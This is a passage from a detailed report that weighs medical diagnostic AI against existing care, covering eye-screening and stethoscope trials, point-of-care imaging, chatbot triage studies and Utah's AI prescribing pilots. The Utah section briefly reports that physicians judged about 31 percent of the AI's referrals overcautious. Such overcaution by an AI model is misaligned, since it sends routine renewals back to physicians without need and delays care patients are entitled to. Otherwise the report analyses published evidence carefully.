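Perfect software would get 16 people to the eye hospital. If specialists reviewed the rejected photographs and were as accurate as the software, the number would rise to 19. If everyone with a referral went to the appointment, it would be 30. A health service with these figures might therefore do more good by providing a bus to the hospital than by improving the software.

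The calculation is rough because it combines figures from different countries, treats the share of rejected images as a share of patients, and assumes that people who drop out at each step are as likely to have the disease as those who stay. It also leaves out patients who attend the appointment but do not get the treatment they need.

Software can improve the other steps too. The Rwandan trial compared patients who got their AI result on the spot with others who waited for a human grader. Among those who waited, 39.6 percent went to their appointment, 12 percentage points fewer than in the AI group. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.048). If the calculation used 39.6 percent, it would give 12 people instead of 15, so speed mattered more here than the last 5 points of sensitivity.

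Another way is to bring the eye examination to the patient. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports a US trial in young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an AI examination during their usual diabetes visit completed it. Of the others, who were advised to see an eye doctor, only 22 percent went. Of the 25 patients with a positive AI result, 16 (64 percent) saw an eye doctor within six months.

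*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a review from August 2026, compares that 64 percent with the 22 percent in the control group as if both were patients with abnormal results. But the 22 percent were young people who went for a first examination, and none of them had the disease. The trial is good evidence that more patients complete an eye examination when it's available where they already are, but it doesn't show that they are more likely to follow up an abnormal result when it comes from AI.

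### The stethoscope that doctors put away

British family doctors have much better access to tests than the clinics in the Lancet Commission's figures, but they may not use a new device if it takes too much time. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 205 UK general practices, with more than 1.5 million patients, randomly assigned to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and its software checks for a weakly pumping heart, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke.

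Across all the practices, the stethoscopes made no detectable difference to the number of new heart failure diagnoses. The rate in the AI practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports no significant increase in atrial fibrillation diagnoses either.

The results look very different for the patients whom doctors examined with the device. They were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the other practices, 3.45 times as likely with atrial fibrillation, and 1.92 times as likely with valve disease. Newspapers reported these figures in August 2025, months before the results for all practices appeared. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, explains the difference in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers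 had randomised practices, but doctors chose which patients to examine with the device. The comparison therefore depends on how well the researchers matched those patients with similar ones elsewhere, and they could trace only about half of the patients examined.

Imperial College London led the trial, and in its account, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf says that the device performed well but that low use limited its effect. Low use is certainly part of the explanation. Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 patients, so they used the device on at most 1.8 percent of those patients. After 12 months, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using it or rarely used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's leaders, said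 that the device added steps to appointments and didn't work well with electronic health records.

But low use may not be the whole explanation. If the examined patients had an average risk of heart failure, and the device really made a diagnosis 2.33 times as likely, total diagnoses in the AI practices would have risen by about 2.4 percent:

0.018 × (2.33 − 1) = 0.024

The trial could easily have missed such a small increase. But the examined patients probably had a much higher risk than average. A commenter on StatsChat notes that they were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. If their risk was five times the average, total diagnoses should have risen by about 12 percent, well outside the trial's confidence interval. This is only a rough check, because doctors examined patients throughout the year and may have examined some of them twice. Still, it suggests the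 figure of 2.33 is too high. Doctors may have used the device when they already suspected heart disease, and would have found some of these cases anyway.

*AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* (Galvin, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the patients whom the device flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. This many false alarms can be acceptable if the next step is only a blood test, but the test has to be available.

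*Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports a clearer result from a randomised trial in Nigeria, where an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of a type of heart failure linked to pregnancy, compared with routine obstetric care. The usual test is an ultrasound scan of the heart, which is scarce in such settings. That scarcity may explain why the device made more difference there than in Britain, but the two trials studied different patients and diseases, so they can't confirm this explanation.

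### When the local reader misses two-thirds of cases

Portable ultrasound machines, X-ray vans and phone cameras let nurses and village health workers collect images that they couldn't interpret alone. Wadie, Zakher and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI that reads such images, with about 78,000 patients in 15 countries. The AI's median sensitivity was 93.6 percent and its median specificity 90.6 percent. How it compared with existing practice depended a great deal on who or what was already doing the job:

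| Disease and country | AI compared with | Sensitivity (AI / comparator) | Specificity (AI / comparator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, rural China | Local radiologists | 92.1% / 32.9% | 94.5% / 99.3% |
| Tuberculosis, Zambia | Ten experienced radiologists | 87% / 76% | 70% / 82% |
| Breast cancer, Mexico | Expert radiologist | 95% / 100% | 79% / 87% |
| Clot in a leg vein, Greece | D-dimer blood test | 100% / 100% | 95.7% / 36.2% |

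In the Chinese study, 76 of 3,705 people at township health centres had tuberculosis. The AI found 70 of them and the local radiologists found 25. The AI also raised 198 false alarms, compared with 25 for the radiologists, or about four extra false alarms for each extra case it found. Most health services would accept that ratio, because tuberculosis is infectious and kills people who go untreated.

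In Zambia, the AI found 11 percentage points more of the people with tuberculosis but wrongly flagged 12 points more of those without it. It may have had a lower threshold for flagging the disease than the experienced radiologists, without being better at distinguishing people who had it from people who didn't. In Mexico, the expert radiologist did better on both measures. Wadie and colleagues call the AI non-inferior there because the difference in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). But the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish non-inferiority, and the AI missed three cancers that the expert found.

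These comparisons suggest that AI helps most where the local standard of reading is low, but they are not strong evidence. Wadie and colleagues rate 14 of the 20 studies, including the Chinese one, as having a high or very high risk of bias. Researchers often gave the definitive test only to people with a positive result, or left many people unchecked. If both the AI and the doctors missed someone with the disease, that person would then not be counted as a miss, so both would look more sensitive than they were.

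The Chinese figures also show why software can increase the need for other equipment. The radiologists working alone would have sent 50 people for further tests, while the AI would have sent 268. If a health centre has no laboratory to confirm tuberculosis, it must treat all 268, including 198 who don't have the disease, or send them somewhere else.

### Ultrasound after an hour's training

Most people can learn to take a usable photograph quickly, but an ultrasound image depends on how the operator holds and moves the probe. To look for a clot in a leg, for example, the operator has to find the right vein and press on it, because a healthy vein flattens and one with a clot does not. Some AI systems guide the operator through these steps as well as analysing the images.

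Wadie and colleagues' review includes two studies, in Greece and Germany, of a system of this kind called ThinkSono Guidance. After an hour's training, staff with no ultrasound experience scanned patients with suspected clots. The studies reported a sensitivity of 100 percent and specificities of 95.7 and 90.6 percent. This is promising, but only about 11 of the 111 patients had a clot, so the true sensitivity could still be as low as 76 percent.

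A Mexican study of breast lumps provides even weaker evidence. A medical student with 30 minutes' training used AI and got every case right, but the study had only 32 patients, and the published prevalence implies that only two of them had the disease.

In a larger Mexican study, the AI had a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 79 percent for breast cancer when specialists took the images with standard equipment. When research coordinators with half an hour's training took them with portable machines, sensitivity fell to 86 percent and specificity to 33 percent. The researchers changed the operators and the machines together, so we can't tell which mattered more. A clinic with similar staff and machines could not expect the accuracy the software achieved with specialists' images.

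The most reliable of the review's seven ultrasound studies is Romanian. Family doctors who had trained for six months scanned the hearts of 1,780 patients, and with AI they had a sensitivity of 89.9 percent and a specificity of 96.5 percent. Wadie and colleagues emphasise that the median training time across the studies was only an hour, and that longer training didn't clearly go with better results. But that median comes from just six studies of different tasks, several of them very small, so it gives a hospital little reason to expect that an hour of training is enough for heart scans.

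### Where software has nothing to read

Places with few specialists often have few machines too. If imaging is essentially absent outside hospitals, as Fleming and colleagues found, many of the clinics that most need help reading X-rays cannot take them. The Chinese township centres stood to gain a lot because they had the machines and lacked only skilled readers.

One option is to send the equipment to the patients. In India, mobile units took chest X-rays of 25,598 people, and the AI detected tuberculosis with a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. But Wadie and colleagues list the operator as a radiologist with 15 years' experience, so the study doesn't show how well the units would work without one. Another option is to use cheaper instruments. In villages in Madagascar, health workers used a phone attached to a microscope to look for intestinal worms. For the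 most common kind of roundworm, the AI's sensitivity was 85.7 percent and its specificity 87.5 percent. Only six of the 20 studies confirmed that the software could work without an internet connection. Working offline would have helped the Thai clinics, and it might be essential in a remote village.

Cheap instruments have limits too. When nurses in India photographed the cervix to screen 2,052 women for cancer, the AI missed more than a third of the cases. That may still be better than no screening if a clinic within reach can treat women who test positive. None of the 20 studies followed patients to find out whether the screening improved their health.

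## What happens when software diagnoses without a clinician?

Many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms without a clinician, and regulators have let a few systems examine or treat patients without a doctor approving each decision. In a randomised trial, chatbots could identify the illness from a written case, but they did not help members of the public identify it. Software that screens for diabetic eye disease on its own has a better record, but it does only that task and needs a specified camera and a trained operator.

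### Ten illnesses and 1,298 volunteers

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) uses ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to get medical help. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

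The researchers gave one or two of these scenarios to each of 1,298 adults in the UK, who had to respond as if they were at home with the illness. Each person was randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that they did so in somewhat under half of cases.

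Choosing the right level of care matters more for safety than identifying the condition, because someone with a bleed in the brain can call an ambulance without knowing what is wrong. The models were much weaker at this, choosing correctly 56.3 percent of the time when working alone. People using them were right at most 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as people without them. A random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary.

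### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see how often a relevant condition came up at all:

| Answers that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

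Accuracy fell by an average of about 26 percentage points when the models had to rely on what users typed. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer.

To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors question them. Someone with a headache may not think to say whether it built up over an hour or struck within seconds, and a model that doesn't ask has to guess. Some users also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

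The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss happened because users were poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were on the doctors' lists. Users included an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 percent of those were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Doctors who consult an LLM also reject some correct advice, but they have medical training to help them judge it.

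The volunteers were paid £2.25 to read about somebody else's symptoms. A person in real pain might describe it more fully or try harder to get good advice, but fear could also make them do worse.

The models are also old, because the trial ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but doubt that the gains will carry over to real users. Their results lend that doubt some support. Models sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions where their users scored below 20 percent. When an LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but it did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A newer model that asks better questions could still do much better with the public, but a company would have to test it on people to find out.

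### ChatGPT Health on emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested how well it judges urgency, using 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers. Three physicians had independently rated the cases as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency (AAFP, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*).

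ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency and badly on the lowest and highest. It recommended more urgent care than necessary in 65 percent of the non-urgent cases and less urgent care than necessary in 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, and a case in which the patient's breathing was about to fail.

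epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes the effect of playing down the symptoms, which made the advice much more likely to shift towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7). This is worrying because people often do play down their symptoms. The patient's race and gender made no significant difference. Messages directing suicidal users to crisis support appeared inconsistently.

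The same summary gives error rates of 35 percent for non-urgent cases and 48 percent for emergencies, but these are almost certainly the shares that ChatGPT Health got right. Emergencies are at the top of the scale, so the only possible error is to rate them too low. ChatGPT Health did this in 52 percent of emergencies, which leaves 48 percent correct. Non-urgent cases are at the bottom, so they can only be rated too high, and the 65 percent that were leave 35 percent correct.

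In the published peer review file, one reviewer called the design and analysis rigorous. The reviewer's main objection was that the model's tendency to choose the middle of the scale and underestimate emergencies probably reflects its training data. That may explain the errors, but they would still endanger a patient with ketoacidosis.

The 52 percent figure is also less precise than 960 answers would suggest. Only some of the 60 cases were emergencies, and one emergency that the model consistently misjudges can add 16 errors. Because clinicians wrote the cases, the test can't measure how well the tool works for ordinary users. Real users might leave out an important symptom, as Bean's volunteers did, or mention it after a follow-up question.

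Commenting on both studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji expects LLMs to improve but thinks human clinicians are better at real-world triage for now. This is plausible, since a triage nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe. But Bean and colleagues didn't test any clinicians, and in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two attending internists made fewer correct diagnoses than o1 from the same triage notes. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare a chatbot with a nurse or telephone advice line, using patients who had just fallen ill.

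### The first diagnostic AI allowed to work alone

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. It was the first diagnostic AI that the agency allowed to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images. The evidence came from the 900-person trial that Sánchez cites, which took place at ten American primary care sites (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). The software's maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end.

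The system depended on a camera and its operators as well as the software. Each site had a specified camera that could usually photograph the retina without eye drops to widen the pupil. The operators were clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before and received four hours' training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked the image quality within seconds. After three failed attempts, they used the drops and tried up to three more times. Nearly a quarter of the patients needed the drops.

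The reference standard used more extensive imaging than the software received. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a scan of the retina's layers, and three expert readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs by majority vote.

After discussions with the FDA, the researchers had set targets of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. The software achieved 87.2 and 90.7 percent. But the formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the 85 percent target. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent in the laboratory, where the reference standard came from the same images that the software read.

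Most of the software's misses were less serious cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed retinopathy that threatened their sight. It gave no result for 33 people because their images were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. If all 33 went to an eye doctor, the system would catch 183 of 208 people with retinopathy, or 88 percent. If none did, it would catch 173, or 83 percent.

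The trial did not compare the software with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly had a sensitivity of 33 to 73 percent against the same grading scale, but those specialists saw different patients. A specialist might also notice other diseases. The software wasn't designed to detect glaucoma, and it did not flag six of the 11 people whose photographs showed a possible sign of it.

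### Eight years of later use

The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that by 2026 the maker was reporting that more than 1,000 clinics had the system, now called LumineticsCore. That figure doesn't show how many patients those clinics examined or whether fewer of them lost their sight. There is better evidence that AI examinations improve access. In the American trial of young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI examination at their usual clinic completed it.

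According to the same review, "autonomous" here means only that the software decides who should see a specialist, and the specialist makes the final diagnosis. The maker also accepts liability by contract, which the review calls exceptional. A person who follows a chatbot's advice to stay at home may have neither a specialist's diagnosis nor a maker that accepts liability.

Companies have since tested similar systems with other cameras. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a study that the maker of LumineticsCore ran in 2023 on a version that uses a handheld camera and one image per eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a competing product in more than 1,200 patients. New trials make sense when the equipment changes, because a camera that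 captures less of the retina gives the software less information.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a 2026 paper on training eye-screening software, notes that autonomous systems gain speed and access but lose continual expert feedback. A clinic can recover some of this feedback by sending specialists a random sample of images, including ones the software cleared, because any cases it missed will be among those.

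### Utah's prescription pilots

A Utah state office can suspend some state rules for a company trying out AI, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. The first such agreement for prescriptions, in January 2026, was with the company Doctronic. Its AI handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The AI can't start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment plan.

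The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It wanted the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The board argued that renewing a prescription can require a new assessment of side effects, doses and interactions with other drugs. State officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every recommendation.

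TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, and physicians considered 31 percent of these referrals overcautious. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 that physicians wanted more information about, and referred about 87 that they thought it was overcautious to refer.

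These figures measure agreement between the physicians and the AI, and the physicians relied on information the AI had gathered. If it had failed to ask about dizziness, they might have approved a blood pressure drug that was making the patient fall. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison, reporting that clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. An outside evaluation has also begun. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit.

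In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health, the company running the pilot, treats mild to moderate acne in adults for $4.99 a month. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles with a phone. The AI then chooses from a fixed list of topical treatments. The pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs.

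Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it is issued. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly check, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that the company plans to review 10 percent of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

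### What 100 or 500 patients can reveal

A pilot of this size can expose a common fault quickly. If the AI misread the photographs of people with dark skin, for example, physicians would probably notice within the first 100 patients, provided that enough of them had dark skin. Rare harm is another matter. The table gives the chance that at least one patient would be seriously harmed, and the harm noticed, for three possible rates:

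| True rate of serious harm | At least one case in 100 patients | At least one case in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, it would most likely cause no serious harm in a trial of 500 patients. When an event doesn't occur in n cases, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The rate of serious harm could therefore be as high as about 3 percent after 100 patients without any, or 0.6 percent after 500. If 100,000 people later used the product, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean serious harm to 600 of them.

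An AI can also easily meet the 95 percent agreement target by luck in the first stage. If physicians would approve 93 percent of its prescriptions in the long run, it still has about a 29 percent chance of getting at least 95 approvals out of 100. The target treats all disagreements alike, so five patients who got a slightly weaker cream than the physician would have chosen count the same as five whose rash the AI mistook for acne.

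Physicians also see only the photographs and answers that the patient submitted, so if a woman doesn't mention that she is pregnant, both the AI and the physician may approve a cream that doctors advise against in pregnancy. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients may catch some of these problems later.

According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If it had treated that many patients, followed them up and found no serious harm, the highest plausible rate of such harm would fall to 0.03 percent. But the company's published result is that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations, which doesn't measure patient outcomes.

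These gaps are tolerable for acne creams, which are unlikely to cause serious harm whoever prescribes them, and the alternative may be months of waiting or no treatment. The gaps would matter more if Nolla used a successful pilot to justify riskier prescriptions. The company is exploring birth control, and about one in 1,000 users of some contraceptive pills develops a blood clot each year. Even if the AI doubled that risk by prescribing the pill to women who shouldn't take it, 500 patients would be far too few to show the increase.

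Legion, another company in Utah, has to meet stricter targets for its refill pilot. Under terms set out by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians check the first 250 cases in advance and must agree with more than 98 percent of them, then check the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99 percent. Even if none of the 1,250 cases led to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could plausibly be as high as about 0.24 percent, or more than one in 500.

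### What regulators require

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so federal law still applies under its 12-month contract with Nolla. The contract, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), specifies that the state isn't endorsing the product and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm its AI causes. That is an improvement on the Doctronic contract, which Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, criticised as unclear about who is responsible for injuries.

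Nolla may also need the FDA's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about whether the AI is a medical device and whether federal law lets software prescribe at all. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill pilot, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* adds that the agency called the matter outside its remit.

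The FDA was much stricter with the eye-screening system. It discussed the trial's design and targets in advance, then authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. American law exempts some software that advises clinicians, but the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Regulation still depends heavily on what the maker says its product is for, so a company that offers a chatbot for general health information can reach millions of people without a trial like IDx's, even if many of them use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

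The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies diagnostic software by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent body, and the requirements are strictest where an error could cause death or irreversible harm. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds that high-risk systems must allow for human oversight, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every result. Britain has its own device regulations but still accepts many products approved under the EU's. One is EyeArt, another retinopathy system, which had a sensitivity of 95.7 percent for disease needing referral in a study of 30,405 screening episodes in England's national programme.

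Utah officials are considering a model closer to how doctors qualify. An AI would first pass an FDA evaluation, then work under state supervision in a "digital residency", and would remain subject to discipline by the licensing authority afterwards. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also argued for licensing AI to common standards. Utah has asked its medical board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

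## Why do people disagree about the right comparison?

Before regulators can license diagnostic software as they license doctors, they have to decide how good it must be. The FDA raised this question in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Its suggestions include comparing the software with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A panel is the harder standard because its members can correct one another's mistakes. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

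### The care people actually get

Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, stated one view in the title of a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have*. Existing health care includes wrong diagnoses and long waits.

Tammy MacDonald, who lives near Boston, needed refills of her blood pressure medicine and a follow-up after a breast cancer scare when her doctor died suddenly. None of the ten practices she called was taking new patients, though a few offered her an appointment in a year and a half or two years. She eventually joined an online service in which patients reach a doctor through an AI tool. KFF Health News' *Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only* reports that 15,000 patients in the same hospital system had no primary care provider at the time. The Public's Radio's *Your next primary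 care doctor could be online only*, which also tells her story, reports that about 17 percent of American adults have no primary care physician.

Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026), by Elizabeth Nolan Brown, argues that AI could improve patients' health if we allowed wider use of it. Besides the results from Brodeur and colleagues, she cites a Mayo Clinic study of CT scans from people who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The AI detected the cancer an average of 475 days before clinicians did. This compares the software with the care those patients received, as Kohane recommends. But everyone in that comparison had cancer, so it can't show how many healthy people the software would wrongly flag. Brown also objects to laws in Nevada and Illinois, but these restrict AI in mental health care, so repealing them would do little for people with cancer.

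Critics worry that health services will use a low baseline to excuse poor care. The physician Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care, and AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". A health service that counts a chatbot as adequate care for people like MacDonald has less reason to find them a doctor. Kohane's side can reply that refusing the software doesn't get them a doctor either. A health service could offer the software now and still count those patients as lacking a doctor, which would keep the shortage visible.

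### A stricter standard for machines

When a Copenhagen hospital began using software to diagnose arthritis from knee X-rays, the software got the first patient wrong. The team had spent almost a year planning and had tested it on local patients, but they were surprised by how sceptical the mistake made them. They then asked colleagues at a morning meeting what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on these X-rays. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports average answers of 11.3 percent for people and 6.8 percent for AI.

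Those averages come from 44 employees of one radiology department, including secretaries. The researchers excluded a 45th, who would have accepted error rates of 30 percent from people and 80 percent from AI. Including that person would bring the averages closer, to about 11.7 percent for people and 8.4 percent for AI. In an earlier test the software's error rate was 13 percent, and human readers' rates on a similar task were 10 to 14 percent. The software was therefore about as accurate as people but would have failed the staff's standard for AI.

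*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger Swedish survey that found the same preference. The survey went to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public, and 45 percent of the physicians and 31 percent of the public replied. One question described a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain need urgent care. The nurse refers 84 of every 100 emergencies, but also 66 of every 100 people who don't need urgent care. Physicians wanted AI to catch 95 of the emergencies, and the public wanted all 100. Both groups also wanted unnecessary referrals cut from 66 to 50.

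Rasmus Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that software could avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick, but it would then be useless. The public's standard also limits unnecessary referrals, so software couldn't meet it that way. Perhaps no software could meet that standard, and no finite study could prove that software never misses an emergency.

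People have several reasons for being stricter with machines. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive coworkers because they know and like them, and fear AI errors that nobody can predict or explain. A person may also learn from a mistake, while most authorized software will keep giving the same answer to the same X-ray. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* accepted that people make mistakes, but questioned why anyone would introduce a technology that also makes them.

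A strict standard can also harm patients. Suppose software catches 90 of every 100 chest-pain emergencies and makes no more unnecessary referrals than the nurse. Both groups in the Swedish survey would reject it, so out of every 100 emergencies, the nurse would continue to miss six that the software would have caught. Arvidsson and colleagues themselves note that even a modestly accurate system can be valuable if it saves work or gives more people access to care.

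A good reply is that software often does worse in clinics than in the laboratory. The eye-screening system IDx-DR lost about 10 points of sensitivity between the laboratory and its clinical trial, though part of the drop came from a tougher reference standard. If the chest-pain software also lost 10 points, a score of 95 would become 85, hardly better than the nurse. A safety margin therefore makes sense for laboratory results, but less so once researchers have measured the software's accuracy in the clinics that will use it.

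### Doctors work in teams

Some doctors, including Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy in *AI vs doctors*, a 2025 article on the *BMJ Leader* blog, think that comparing AI with doctors is the wrong question. They object that Microsoft tested doctors without letting them consult textbooks or colleagues, which is part of ordinary medical practice. They think developers should aim to "make good doctors even better". They also write that people and AI together consistently outperform either alone, but the paper they cite for this is about several LLMs conferring with one another.

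In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite view. They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will make the results worse. Their main evidence, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. Emanuel and colleagues also cite chess, where by 2017 computers could beat even the best teams of people and computers.

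Two of the four authors have a financial interest in AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Their argument still fits some of the trials on written cases. In the management test where GPT-4 alone scored 42 percent, doctors using it scored 41 percent, as Wei Xing notes in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions. But in Roemer and colleagues' trial, medical students with an LLM did better than the LLM alone. Chess is also a poor guide to medicine, because a chess computer has the position of every piece, while diagnostic software may have only what somebody has found and typed in. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They limit their prediction to cognitive tasks, and expect AI to be ready to do some of these alone by 2030.

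Carvalho and colleagues are right that a doctor without colleagues or books is a poor stand-in for a hospital. But even when doctors work in teams, comparing a doctor with the software is still necessary. When the two disagree, whoever decides which answer to follow needs to know which is more often right about this kind of patient. The comparison also matters to people who have no team to consult, such as someone deciding at two in the morning whether to trust a chatbot about chest pain.

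### After the diagnosis

Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, accepts that AI is becoming very good at diagnosis, but argues in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors are still better at deciding what to do next.

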